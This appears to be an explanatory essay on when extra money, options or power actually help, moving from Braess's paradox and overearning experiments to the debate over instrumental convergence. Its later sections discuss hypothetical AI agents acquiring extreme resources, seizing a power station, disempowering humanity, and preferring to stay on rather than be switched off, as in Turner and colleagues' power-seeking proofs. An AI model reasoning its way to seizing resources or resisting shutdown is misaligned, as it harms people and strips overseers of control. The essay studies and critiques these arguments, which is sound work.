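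It is also hard to correct for these influences, because they can work in opposite directions. Schumpe and colleagues' theory implies that torture should seem more effective to people who care both about getting information and about not hurting anyone, but Liu and Ditto's findings suggest that people who think torture is wrong usually see it as less effective. Perhaps people see a means as more effective when they have chosen to bear its downsides themselves, and as less effective when they disapprove of what it does to others. Neither set of experiments tested this, so a person who notices that an action has downsides or is wrong can't raise or lower their estimate by a standard amount.

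A safer approach is to judge effectiveness before discussing cost, ethics or other benefits. Suppose a council is considering a night-time curfew for teenagers to reduce burglaries. Each councillor could write down how many burglaries a year they think the curfew would prevent, before the council discusses whether it is fair, what it would cost to enforce, and whether it would also make the streets quieter. This order is a precaution that has not been proven to work. Schumpe and colleagues recommend testing whether people's answers change if they think about the harm first.

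Councillors who have strong feelings about curfews can ask whether their estimate would be different if the curfew were cheap and nobody objected to it. If so, they should look for a reason cost or unfairness would affect the number of burglaries. A strict curfew might keep more burglars at home, for example, but the councillors should count that effect only once and rely on results from other towns if they can find them. A councillor who thinks the curfew is unfair can then vote against it without having to believe it won't work.

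## Whether more money, options or power helps

Councillors who disagree about whether a curfew would reduce burglaries may still agree that a bigger budget would help. They could spend it on patrols or street lighting, and if neither worked, on something else. Money is an all-purpose resource, like time, options and power. People often judge such resources by the rule that more is better, without asking what they would do with the extra. A version of this rule can be proved, but the proof depends on conditions that often don't hold.

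### Adding options for a perfect chooser

Suppose a person has to choose one option from a set S. Let V(s) be the expected value of option s, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up. (If the person has only one goal, V(s) can be the chance of achieving it.) Now add some new options to make a larger set T, and leave the old ones exactly as they were. The best expected value the person can get does not fall:

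1. The best option in S, call it s\*, is also in T.
2. The best value in T is therefore at least V(s\*), which was the best value in S.

The same reasoning applies to money. A person with £1,000 can leave £900 in the bank and do everything that a person with £100 can do.

An extra option can help even if it is no better than the old one on average, as long as the person learns something about the options before choosing. Suppose a commuter's train takes 20 or 40 minutes with equal probability, and so does the bus, independently of the train. With only the train, the commuter travels for 30 minutes on average. If the commuter can check both before leaving home, the journey is slow only when both are slow, which happens a quarter of the time. The average is 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 40 = 25 minutes, so having the bus saves 5 minutes. The bus saves no time on average if the commuter has to buy a ticket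 the night before, without knowing which will be faster.

The proof assumes that adding options uses no resources, that the old options stay as good as they were, and that the person picks the best option. Even then, it shows only that more options do no harm, not that they help.

### When the extra makes no difference

More money raises the chance of achieving a goal only if it pays for a better way to achieve it than the person already had. In Sharadin's example, someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner store is just as likely to succeed with a dollar as with a million dollars.

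Many goals have a threshold like this. Someone who needs £400 for a plane ticket and has £300 gains nothing from another £50 but a great deal from the £50 after that. Money beyond £400 doesn't help them buy the ticket, though a little extra may be useful in case the fare goes up, and most of that benefit comes from the first few pounds. Whether more money helps therefore depends on how much the person already has and what they want.

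Sharadin also mentions goals that great wealth would defeat, such as belonging to the middle class. These don't contradict the proof, because someone with that goal who inherits a million dollars can give most of it away. But some inheritances are harder to get rid of. An heir who can't sell a crumbling country house may have to pay for its repairs, in which case the inheritance adds new options but leaves less money for the old ones.

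### Having a resource and pursuing it

So far, the extra resources have simply appeared. Usually people have to try to get them, which takes effort and may fail.

Suppose a charity wants to open a clinic by the end of the year. With its present budget, the chance of success is 0.90. With a much larger grant, the chance would be 0.92. Applying for the grant would take staff away from the clinic for months, and the application has a 70% chance of succeeding. If it fails, the charity will be behind schedule and short of money, and its chance of opening the clinic will be only 0.50. The chance of opening on time if the charity applies is

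0.70 × 0.92 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.644 + 0.150 = 0.794.

Having the grant rather than the present budget would raise the chance of achieving the goal by 2 percentage points, but pursuing it rather than getting on with the clinic lowers that chance by 10.6 points. A manager who says that "the grant would help" is right about having it, but would be wrong to apply for it on those grounds.

More generally, let M be the chance of the goal with moderate means, E the chance with extreme means, and F the chance after a failed attempt to get them. If E is larger than F, trying is worthwhile only if the probability of getting the extreme means is greater than

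(M − F) / (E − F).

For the charity, this is 0.40/0.42, or about 95%. If its present budget gave it only a 0.60 chance, the figure would be 0.10/0.42, or about 24%, and it should apply. So the same grant, with the same odds, can be worth applying for if an organisation is short of money but not if it already has nearly enough. If a failed application left the charity no worse off, F would equal M, and any chance of getting the grant would justify applying.

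### When everyone gets the new option

The proof applies to one person choosing alone. If other people get the new option too, their choices can make the old options worse. The mathematician Dietrich Braess described a road network in which this happens.

In a standard version, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End every morning, through either town A or town B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End are narrow, and each takes one minute for every 100 drivers on it. The roads from Start to B and from A to End are wide, and each always takes 45 minutes. If 2,000 drivers take each route, everyone spends 20 minutes on a narrow road and 45 on a wide one, or 65 minutes in total, and nobody can save time by switching.

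The government then builds a link from A to B that takes no time to cross. Even with all 4,000 drivers on it, a narrow road takes 40 minutes, while a wide one takes 45. Each driver therefore does best to take the narrow road to A, cross the link, and take the narrow road to End. When everyone does this, the journey takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes, 15 more than before. A driver who goes back to either old route will need 85.

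None of the drivers has made a mistake. If only one of them could use the link, that driver's journey would fall from 65 minutes to about 40, as expected from the proof. The link does harm because the other drivers can use it too, which slows the old routes from 65 minutes to 85. Someone who imagines using a new road but forgets that everyone else will use it too could easily misjudge whether it helps or harms.

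Amnon Rapoport and colleagues tested whether this happens with real people in *Choice of Routes in Congested Traffic Networks* (2009). In two experiments, groups of people repeatedly chose routes through simulated networks, with and without the extra links. As people gained experience, they kept using the links and moved towards the routes that the theory predicts, and their earnings fell sharply. Practice couldn't help them because each person was already choosing well given what the others did.

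The researchers designed these networks to produce the paradox, so the results don't show how often a new road makes real traffic worse. Extra money can also fail to help when everyone gets it. If one person bidding for a house gets an extra £20,000, they are more likely to win, but if every bidder gets it, the price will probably go up and the same person will win as before.

### Winning by giving up an option

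Extra options can also do harm when an opponent knows about them. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained how people can gain by limiting their own options. An army that burns the bridge behind it can no longer retreat, so an enemy who was counting on a retreat may decide not to attack.

In one of Schelling's examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller can't get more than $15,000 from anyone else. The two could agree on any price in between. But if the buyer makes a binding bet with a third party, promising to forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000, a price of $17,000 would cost them $22,000 in total. That is more than the house is worth to them, so they would refuse. The seller does better to accept $16,000 than to sell to anyone else.

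The buyer has made every price above $16,000 worse for themselves and has gained by it. If they had kept the power to pay $18,000, they might have ended up paying it. For the same reason, a negotiator with no authority to make concessions can sometimes get a better deal than one who is free to compromise.

This works only if the other side finds out in time and believes it. If the seller doesn't know about the bet and holds out for $18,000, there is no sale, and the buyer loses a house they would gladly have bought at that price. If the seller has made a similar bet not to accept less than $19,000, they both lose. Giving up an option is therefore a risky way to win, but it shows that having more power doesn't always help.

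People can use the same method on themselves. Someone who is trying to stop smoking may do better with no cigarettes in the house. A person who always chose perfectly would leave them in the packet, but not everyone can rely on doing that.

### Working for points

People can also go wrong by pursuing a resource for its own sake. AcaWiki's *Medium maximization* describes a 2003 experiment in which Christopher Hsee and colleagues offered students ice cream for a short task. Some could work six minutes for a gallon of vanilla or seven minutes for a gallon of pistachio. About three-quarters of this group chose the shorter task.

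Other students earned points instead, 60 for the six-minute task and 100 for the seven-minute one. They could exchange 50 to 99 points for vanilla, but needed 100 for pistachio. More than half of these students chose the longer task.

The points had no value of their own, so both groups faced the same real choice. Some students may have taken the higher number of points as a sign that the pistachio was better, as shoppers do with high prices, but they presumably knew which flavour they liked. Hsee and colleagues offer a more likely explanation, that 100 points looked like an advantage over 60 and distracted students from what the points would buy.

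### Earning more than one can use

It is harder to tell whether people earn too much money. Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013) reports that output per hour in the United States more than quadrupled between 1950 and 2012, while the average working year fell only from 1,963 hours to 1,790. People could have worked far less for the income they had in 1950. But they may have wanted larger houses or a more comfortable retirement, so this doesn't show that they were wrong to work as much as they did.

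In *Overearning*, Hsee, Zhang and colleagues (2013) tried to remove such reasons. Participants listened to pleasant piano music and could earn chocolates by pressing a button that interrupted it with a noise like sawing wood. High earners got a chocolate for every 20 presses, and low earners got one for every 120. Afterwards they could eat as many of their chocolates as they liked, but they knew from the beginning that they couldn't take any away.

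The high earners earned 10.7 chocolates on average and ate 4.3, while the low earners earned 2.5. Hsee and colleagues say that people worked about the same amount whatever their earning rate, and conclude that people work until they are tired instead of until they have enough. The averages imply about 214 presses for the high earners and 300 for the low earners, so the high earners may have eased off a little. But they needed only 86 presses to earn the chocolates they ate.

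Someone who isn't sure how hungry they will be might sensibly earn one or two spare chocolates, but hardly six. According to HuffPost, the high earners predicted that they would eat 3.75, close to the number they ate. They seem to have known roughly how many chocolates they could use but kept earning anyway. The low earners earned fewer than they thought they could eat, which would be surprising if people simply believed that more is always better. People may instead stop when they are tired, or the low earners may have decided that another chocolate wasn't worth 120 more bursts of noise.

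In a second experiment, people earned jokes and had to see all of them within three minutes. The best number was about 6.6 jokes, which gave each one 27 seconds on the screen. People earned 11.3 on average, so each got 16 seconds. This time the extra rewards did harm, because people couldn't skip any jokes and each new one took time away from the others.

Hsee and colleagues asked half of the participants to think beforehand about how many jokes they wanted to earn. They earned an average of 6.9 jokes and were happier at the end than the other participants. Asking this one question therefore removed most of the excess, at least in a task where the right amount was easy to work out.

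Pressing a button for chocolates is very different from having a job. Some participants may have found it dull to sit still, or thought that the researchers wanted them to press. Hsee told Chicago Booth Review that the team claimed only that the result might apply directly to real life.

### Paying to keep options open

Shin and Ariely (2004), in *Keeping Doors Open*, studied whether people spend too much on options they don't need. In their computer game, players had 100 clicks to use in three rooms. Each click inside a room paid a few cents, and the average was the same in every room. Moving to another room used up a click and paid nothing. For some players, all the rooms stayed available. For others, the door to any room they neglected shrank with every click and vanished for good after 15 clicks.

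Since all three rooms paid equally well on average, keeping a second or third one open was worth nothing. But players switched rooms more than twice as often when the doors could vanish. They earned 14% less than if they had stayed in one room, while players whose rooms were always available earned 8% less.

Those players didn't know that the rooms were equally good, so some of the switching was a sensible way to find out. But the difference remained in later experiments when players practised first or when the researchers told them that the averages were the same. It also remained when switching cost money in addition to using up a click. Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014), in *Foraging for Alternatives*, found a smaller difference in a similar game. The table shows the average number of switches in 100 clicks.

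| Experiment | Players | Rooms always available | Rooms could vanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shin and Ariely, equal rooms | 157 | 7.5 | 16.7 |
| Shin and Ariely, equal rooms after practice | 86 | 5.4 | 13.3 |
| Shin and Ariely, slightly unequal rooms | 33 | 6.1 | 12.8 |
| Neth and colleagues, slightly unequal rooms | 63 | 5.5 | 8.9 |

People might pay to keep doors open because they want to be able to change their minds, or because they dislike losing things. To separate these explanations, Shin and Ariely let some players bring back a vanished room by clicking on a box, at no extra charge. Because these players could always recover a room, a wish for flexibility gave them no reason to visit a shrinking door. They still switched rooms 10.4 times on average, compared with 6.1 for players whose rooms never vanished. This favours dislike of loss as the explanation, although each group had only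 about 20 players.

Neth and colleagues think that keeping options open is more sensible than it looks, because outside the laboratory a good option may get worse, and then it helps to have another. They told players that slot machines in one casino paid less the longer someone used them, and that machines in another paid more with use. Players switched most in the casino where payouts supposedly fell, especially when rooms could vanish. That was the right response if they believed what they had been told.

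But players also switched more to save threatened rooms in the casino where machines supposedly improved with use. Neth and colleagues suggest that people are rarely sure a good option will stay good, so a general habit of keeping some alternatives may serve them well. This plausibly explains why people have the habit, but it still cost players money in this game.

People give up options more readily when some are much better than others. In *When to Walk Away*, Ejova, Navarro and Perfors (2009) gave 32 people 300 clicks and nine rooms. When all the rooms yielded 3 points on average, people whose rooms could vanish typically still had four to six of them at the end. When the rooms yielded 1, 3 or 5 points, they kept one to three. The exact figures are uncertain because each group had only eight people, but it is plausible that people hold on to options mainly when they can't tell which is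 best.

Later experiments by Navarro (2018) compared people with a computer model that learns from rewards. The model chose much as people did when all the options stayed available, but people's choices differed systematically from the model's when options could vanish. So the threat of losing options seems to change how people choose, not just how often they need to switch.

These researchers recorded what players did but not how useful they thought the extra rooms were, and a player may know that a room is useless and still dislike losing it. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), who did measure beliefs, expected that having a choice would make people feel more likely to get a good outcome even when the choice made no difference. It rarely did, and when it did, it was because some participants already wrongly believed that identical options were different. Giving up too much to keep options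 open is therefore weak evidence that people misjudge how much options help.

### Valuing a flexible resource too little

People can also make the opposite mistake by judging something with many uses to be less useful for each of them, as in the experiments on tomatoes and toothpaste, and less valuable overall.

Spiller and Ariely (2020), in *How does the perceived value of a medium of exchange depend on...*, studied things people can exchange for something else, such as gift cards. If the best use of a $10 gift card is a book that its owner wouldn't otherwise have bought, the card is worth as much as the book, apart from the trouble of using it. Letting the owner spend it on other things too can't make it worth less, for the same reason that adding options can't harm a perfect chooser.

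But people may value the card at something like the average of its uses. Suppose the best use is worth $10 to someone and another is worth $6. By averaging, they would value a card that allows both at $8, which is $2 too little. If the other use were worth only $2, they would value the card at $6, which is $4 too little.

This mistake is easy to miss in averages across people. Suppose 70% of people value a coffee at $5 and a tea at $1, the other 30% have the opposite tastes, and everyone values a voucher for either drink at $4. The average value of a coffee is $3.80 and that of a tea is $2.20, so the voucher seems to be worth more than either. Yet everyone values it at $1 less than the drink they would choose. Spiller and Ariely therefore worked out separately which use each person preferred.

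In two experiments with 2,205 people in total, adding less attractive uses lowered the value that people put on gift cards and similar credit. People undervalued the credit more when the gap between its better and worse uses was larger. The researchers named the possible uses each time, so people hadn't forgotten the better one. People showed no sign of this mistake when they first thought about which use they preferred.

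No study seems to compare this tendency with the tendency to pursue too much. Spiller and Ariely come closest, because a gift card with more uses also gives its owner more choice, which people often like for its own sake. In their experiments, any such liking didn't make up for the less attractive uses. But people deciding what a card is worth aren't working for it or watching options disappear, so these results can't show which tendency is stronger when someone decides whether to take on more paid work.

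The two tendencies can coexist. People could undervalue each extra pound and still earn more pounds than they can use, if they seldom think about what the money is for. Thinking about that first helped both the people earning jokes and those valuing gift cards.

Anyone who thinks more of a resource would help should first name the best thing they would do with the extra and estimate how much that would add to what they can already do. They should then allow for the chance of not getting the resource and for what they would give up by trying. They should also ask who else would get it or know about it.

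Suppose the councillors could apply for a grant for street lighting, which they expect would prevent ten burglaries a year. If they have a 30% chance of getting the grant, applying prevents three burglaries a year on average. If the staff who would prepare the application could instead reorganise the existing patrols and prevent four a year, the council should have them do that, even though it would be glad to have the money.

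## The claim that resources promote almost any goal

Some philosophers argue that resources are useful to almost any agent, meaning anything that acts on goals, whatever those goals are. If they are right, we can predict that almost any capable agent will have a reason to acquire more resources, even if we don't know what it wants them for.

The best-known argument that resources promote almost any goal is about AI. Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that AI systems with goals will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. Bostrom developed a similar idea into a more general thesis about goals in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that an AI of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal, such as counting the grains of sand on Boracay. But things such as survival, better technology and more resources would help with nearly all of these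 goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the idea in *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine three AIs: one that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, one that wants to fill the universe with diamond, and one that wants its reward button to stay pressed. The first could use factories to build computers, the second to make diamonds, and the third to make walls and weapons to guard the button. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that factories don't help with every goal.

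Bostrom considers the objection that people accumulate wealth largely for status, so an AI with nobody to impress might be content with a modest amount. But it could have other uses for resources, such as running faster, making backups or building defences. Advanced technology would also make resources easier to acquire. An AI that could build a self-copying spacecraft could collect resources from many stars with one successful launch, so even a small benefit might justify the effort. Bostrom allows that an AI without such technology, or with equally powerful rivals, might not find it worthwhile to acquire more resources.

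The political philosopher John Rawls had earlier made a claim of the same form, that some goods, which he called primary goods, are useful to people whatever they want from life. He used this idea to work out which principles of justice people would choose if they didn't know their own aims or position in society. Rawls's argument, as Sharadin presents it, is about securing an acceptable share of these goods, whereas Bostrom's much stronger claim is about acquiring an unlimited amount.

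### Extreme rather than what?

Sharadin states Bostrom's argument as two premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if, and only if, doing it promotes one of the agent's goals.
2. Acting to acquire extreme amounts of physical resources promotes a superintelligent agent's goals, almost whatever they are.
3. Therefore, almost any superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to act to acquire extreme amounts of physical resources.

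A superintelligent agent is far more capable than any person. If one acquired extreme amounts of resources, people might be left without enough, so Sharadin agrees that the conclusion would be alarming. The conclusion follows from the premises, and almost everyone accepts the first, so the dispute is about the second. On the contrastive account of promotion, the second premise is incomplete because it doesn't name an alternative.

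Sharadin imagines someone arguing that Brett has a reason to cook and eat people, because doing so rather than eating poison promotes almost any goal he might have, since the poison would kill him. The claim about promotion is probably true, but it is a reason to fear Brett only if he is likely to face a choice between people and poison. If he can have a sandwich instead, the argument doesn't show that he has a reason to prefer people to the sandwich.

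The same problem arises with resources. Compared with acquiring none, acquiring an extreme amount plausibly promotes almost any goal, because an agent without energy or materials can do very little. But this gives the agent a reason to take an extreme amount only when the alternative is nothing. Sharadin points out that people could prevent that situation by guaranteeing every agent, including AI systems, a basic income. This is an objection to Bostrom's argument rather than a policy proposal. If a basic income would remove the danger, the danger can't be as general as the argument implies.

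Sharadin argues that many goals give an agent no reason to acquire extreme rather than moderate amounts of resources. It would be more worrying if almost any goal gave such a reason. The exceptions include easy goals, like buying a stick of gum, and modest ones, like belonging to the middle class. The table compares them with an open-ended goal, for which there is always more to do.

| Goal | Having an extreme amount rather than nothing | Having an extreme amount rather than a moderate one |
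|---|---|---|
| Buying a stick of gum | Helps | Makes no difference |
| Belonging to the middle class | Makes no difference, because neither is middle-class | Gets in the way |
| Calculating as many digits of pi as possible | Helps | Helps |

Sharadin concludes that the comparison which holds for almost any goal isn't dangerous, and that the dangerous comparison doesn't hold for almost any goal.

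The problem arises even without the contrastive account. On Elson's account, which compares an action with the worst available one, acquiring a fortune promotes the goal of buying gum because the buyer could have thrown all their money away. But taking a nap on the way to the shop also promotes that goal, so knowing that an agent has a reason to acquire a fortune doesn't help predict whether the agent will do so.

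Sharadin argues that the fit-based account doesn't support the premise either, because having more resources doesn't make the world match a goal better unless the goal itself involves having them. For example, a millionaire who wants gum gets no closer to having it by gaining another dollar.

This part of the objection is less convincing. Petrol can help someone get to the State Fair without improving the fit, and resources can help in the same way. Sharadin acknowledges that extreme resources could make an agent more likely to finish counting the sand. But anyone who relies on this is appealing to probability again, and has to say what the alternative is.

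### Goals with no limit

Bostrom's examples include goals very different from buying gum, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible. An agent with that goal would benefit from more computers no matter how many it already had.

Sharadin gives two answers. The first is that Bostrom's conclusion is about almost any goal, so even if extreme resources help with open-ended goals, Bostrom would also have to show that most of the goals a superintelligent agent might have are open-ended, and he doesn't. Sharadin cites Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* as evidence that most aren't. Gallow studied what agents would choose if their desires were selected at random, and found that they would favour certain kinds of choices, such as those that leave less to chance.

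But people don't choose goals for AI systems at random. A company might tell a system to maximise the time people spend watching videos, an example *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* mentions in discussing badly specified goals. Even if few possible goals are open-ended, many of the goals people give to AI systems might be.

Sharadin could accept this, and agrees that an agent with certain goals could be very dangerous. The danger would then depend on the kind of goal, and people could reduce it by giving the agent different goals. That is a serious practical problem, but it differs from the one Bostrom described, which was supposed to arise for almost any goal.

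Sharadin's second answer is that the difference between having resources and pursuing them applies to open-ended goals too. How much that difference matters depends on how the agent values what it produces.

Suppose an agent can calculate a trillion digits of pi with moderate resources and 1,000 trillion with extreme ones. If it tries to get extreme resources and fails, people will switch it off after a single digit. The chance of success it needs is given by the charity's rule for grant applications, (M − F) / (E − F), where M, E and F are now the values of moderate resources, extreme resources and failure.

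If every digit is equally valuable to the agent, the required chance is about one in 1,000. If every tenfold increase in the number of digits is equally valuable, then M is 12, E is 15 and F is 0, so the required chance is 12/15, or 80%. Both agents prefer extreme resources to moderate ones, but the first would try for them even if success was very unlikely, while the second would try only if success was likely. The risk of failure is therefore a good reason to doubt that *every* agent with an open-ended goal would pursue extreme resources, but it would do little to deter an agent that values every digit equally.

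### Making sure of a limited goal

An agent with a limited goal might also keep finding uses for resources. Bostrom imagines one whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to check and recheck that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Bostrom returned to the problem in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the book, an agent that wants only ten paperclips always does better by becoming more certain that it has them than by stopping.

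Suppose the agent has a one-in-1,000 chance of having made a mistake, and each check finds and corrects 90% of the mistakes that remain. The first check raises the agent's chance of success by 0.0009, the second by 0.00009 and the third by 0.000009, so the benefit shrinks quickly but never reaches zero.

If so, extreme resources may make success more likely than moderate ones would for many limited goals, even easy ones, but only by a tiny amount. For example, someone buying gum might benefit from a fortune in the unlikely event that the shop has just sold its last packet and another customer wants a high price for theirs.

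Such a tiny benefit gives the agent only a weak reason to act. Sharadin thinks that most of the dangerous reasons of this kind are probably extremely weak, and that an agent will often have stronger reasons to do something else. Similarly, the agent in Bostrom's example keeps checking only as long as this has no relevant drawback and no other action would be better. If every check had a one-in-a-million chance of ruining a paperclip beyond repair, for instance, the agent should stop after three, because the fourth would raise its chance of success by only 0.9 in a million.

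A weak reason can still decide what an agent does if nothing opposes it. An agent that has finished its only task has no better use for its time. Seizing a power station to run more checks could backfire, because people might switch the agent off and melt down the paperclips. But this risk shrinks as the agent becomes more capable, and for an agent that nobody could stop, it might be smaller than the benefit. So the weakness of the reason is reassuring only if the agent would have to give up something it cares about to acquire the resources.

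A deadline would also limit the checking. If the agent wants 32 paperclips on a desk at noon and doesn't care what happens later, no check after noon can make success more likely. The agent could still do damage before noon, but it would have little time to build factories or power stations. *Superintelligence 12* similarly suggests that short time horizons and goals that take few resources to achieve make long-term investment in infrastructure less valuable.

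### Wanting more than one thing

The agents in these examples have a single goal, but most agents want many things. In *Can the AI be satisfied*, another part of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with many goals is especially likely to want unlimited resources. They observe that divers care about oxygen when their equipment fails but don't stockpile ever more canisters. The same people might keep improving the world for as long as they could do so easily, so they can want a limited amount of oxygen and still want more resources for something else.

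An AI could satisfy nearly all its goals with the output of one power station and still want more power for the remaining one. Suppose an AI has 50 goals, each with an independent 5% chance of being impossible to satisfy fully. The chance that it has at least one such goal is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

However, an additional goal can restrain an agent. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad describes having many uses for more money but being unwilling to rob a bank tomorrow, even if it were possible to get away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too. An AI with such concerns might want more resources and still refuse to take them from people.

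If each of the 50 goals also had a 5% chance of being a goal of caring about people, the AI would have a 92% chance of having at least one such goal. Its actions would then depend on which goals mattered more to it. Yudkowsky and Soares would object to giving both kinds of goal the same chance, because they consider it not very plausible that an AI would end up with final goals very similar to people's.

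This disagreement is about what AI systems will want. It is hard to resolve by thinking about resources, because both sides can agree that money and energy are useful for most goals. If an AI is unlikely to care about people, even a weak reason to take their resources is more dangerous, because the AI may have no reason not to.

### When moderate amounts are not enough

Sharadin assumes that people would be safe if agents acquired only moderate amounts of resources. But a goal that takes a limited amount of resources can still take more than people can safely give up. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI might be satisfied with a few solar systems' worth, which is far more than a moderate amount. It would start on Earth and might make the planet uninhabitable before it finished.

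An AI may also be able to try to get more resources without giving up those it has. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to how people treat chimpanzees. People destroy chimpanzees' habitat even though they have plenty of land elsewhere and most people bear the animals no ill will. People can keep their own land and use the chimpanzees' too.

This also complicates the idea of a guaranteed income, which would spare an agent the choice between extreme resources and nothing but could make it less risky to seek more. If the agent kept its income whatever it did, a failed attempt to acquire extreme resources would still leave it with a moderate amount. Any chance of success would then justify trying, provided that extreme resources helped with the goal at all. The agent would have a reason to be content with a moderate amount if it would lose the income by trying to take more.

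*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) takes a position between Bostrom's and Sharadin's. Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of final goals, but argues that the claim may not help much in predicting what an agent will do. Often we can't tell which option would give an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, one option might give an agent control of a bank and another control of a laboratory. The bank might be more useful for buying land and the laboratory for curing a disease, so neither option gives the agent more power for every purpose.

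The claim is more useful for predicting what an agent will do when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. An agent that could bring about almost any outcome could do nearly everything it could have done with the bank or the laboratory. That much power would therefore be at least as good as the alternatives for most goals, for the same reason that extra options can't harm a perfect chooser. Tarsney's conclusion is consistent with Sharadin's examples, because someone who only wants gum gains little from ruling the world. But it also suggests that Bostrom's thesis may be most accurate for the agents people worry about most.

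### One comparison mistaken for another

Sharadin's objection may explain why the second premise seems obvious. When people hear that resources help with almost any goal, they may imagine having none and correctly agree. They may then think they have agreed that an extreme amount is better than a moderate one. Both claims can be expressed as "resources help", so the change would be easy to miss.

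This is only a hypothesis. Bostrom and Sharadin argue from examples, and neither reports a survey or experiment on how people judge the claim. People who accept the claim might instead be thinking of open-ended goals, or of the small chance that a limited goal will fail, and then they may be partly right. The experiment in which people earned too many chocolates isn't good evidence for the hypothesis, because the participants seemed to know roughly how many they could eat.

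Researchers could test the hypothesis with a goal for which they can calculate the answer, such as a traveller's goal of buying a £400 plane ticket. They could ask one group whether having £10,000 would help, a second whether having £10,000 rather than nothing would help, and a third whether having £10,000 rather than £500 would. If people usually imagine having nothing as the alternative, the first group should answer like the second.

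The researchers could then ask everyone whether the traveller should swap a guaranteed £500 for a 90% chance of £10,000. The swap would lower the chance that the traveller can buy the ticket from 100% to 90%. If the hypothesis is right, people who had just agreed that £10,000 is better than nothing should recommend the swap more often than people who had compared £10,000 with £500. Some people might recommend the swap because they want the traveller to be rich, so the researchers would need to make clear that buying the ticket is the only goal.

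Anyone who hears that a resource helps with almost any goal should ask how much of the resource the speaker means and what the alternative is. They should test the claim both on a goal that can be fully achieved and on one that can always be taken further, and estimate how much the extra amount would help and what the agent would risk to get it.

Suppose an office gives an AI system £300 to book a room for 40 people next Friday. The £300 helps much more than no money would. Having £30,000 instead would help only if every room costing £300 or less were taken, which is unlikely, and after Friday it wouldn't help at all. But if the office asks the system to attract as many people as possible to its events, extra money could keep helping for years. Before setting that goal, the office should decide how much the system may spend and make sure it can't get more without permission.

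## Whether goal-directed systems would pursue resources

Bostrom argues that extreme resources would help with almost any goal, and Sharadin replies that this depends on the alternative. Whoever is right, an agent could benefit from more resources and still not try to get them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together:

1. Some means, such as money and power, would help with a wide range of goals.
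2. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those means.
3. They would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Human behaviour illustrates how much each claim adds. Nearly everyone would benefit from more money, and most adults work to earn it. Few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad points out that most people don't find the idea of ruling the world appealing, so expecting to fail is only part of the reason they don't try.

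The second claim depends on what the agent would have to give up or risk by trying, and on what else it wants. The third also depends on how much the agent would try to get and how much it minds harming people. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to countries, which can seek power without destroying every rival, partly because they may care at least a little about people elsewhere.

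Several researchers have tried to prove whether goal-directed systems would pursue resources, rather than rely on intuition. As with the Monty Hall problem, the answers are certain only if the assumptions are true.

### A fork in the road

Suppose an agent comes to a fork and can't turn back. Going left leads to outcome A, while going right lets it choose B, C or D. Nobody knows what the agent wants, so all 24 ways of ranking the four outcomes are equally likely. Each outcome comes first in six rankings, so the agent's favourite is on the right in 18 of the 24, or three quarters.

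This differs from the proof that extra options can't harm a perfect chooser, because an agent that goes right gives up A. If it wants A most, it should go left. Going right is only the better guess, because it leads to more outcomes.

Even that guess depends on treating all rankings as equally likely. If A is "finish the report and stop", and designers have trained the agent to pursue exactly that, A may rank first far more than a quarter of the time.

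The ranking also doesn't show what the agent would risk in order to go right. Suppose it values each outcome somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely and the four values unrelated. The left is then worth 0.5 on average, and the best outcome on the right is worth 0.75. If going right might destroy the agent, which it values at 0, the chance that it goes right is

0.75 × (1 − risk of destruction).

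A one-in-three risk lowers this chance to one half, and the number of outcomes no longer helps predict which option the agent will choose.

### What "most goals" means in the proofs

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a much more general result. In its model, an agent moves between states of its environment and receives a reward in each. A reward function, which lists the reward for every state, represents the agent's goal. The agent is optimal if it always collects as much reward as possible.

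They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)].

Here V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s at the start, which the agent can't influence. A reward counts γ times as much if it comes one step later, where γ is between 0 and 1. The factor in front turns the total into an average reward per step. With the random values above, an agent that has gone left has a power of 0.5, and one that has gone right has a power of 0.75.

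The proof pairs reward functions by swapping the rewards for A and B. If going left is better under one reward function, going right is better after the swap. So at least as many reward functions make going right better as make going left better.

Turner and colleagues use this idea to define "most" in a special sense. They take a reward function and make every possible version of it by rearranging its rewards among the states. "Most" reward functions favour going right if, for every starting reward function, at least as many versions favour right as favour left. The table applies this test to two sets of rewards at the fork.

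| Rewards | Versions that favour the right | Versions that favour the left | Versions where it makes no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One outcome worth 10, three worth 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Three outcomes worth 10, one worth 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Both rows pass the test, but the agent in the second row is easy to please and usually has no reason to prefer the right. A reader told that "most goals" favour keeping options open could easily imagine something stronger than this.

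In these models, being switched off is usually a single state that the agent can never leave, while staying on leads to many others. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player about to run into a ghost can reach thousands of lasting situations by turning away and only one by carrying on. Turner and colleagues conclude that staying alive is the better choice under most reward functions, including ones unrelated to Pac-Man's usual score.

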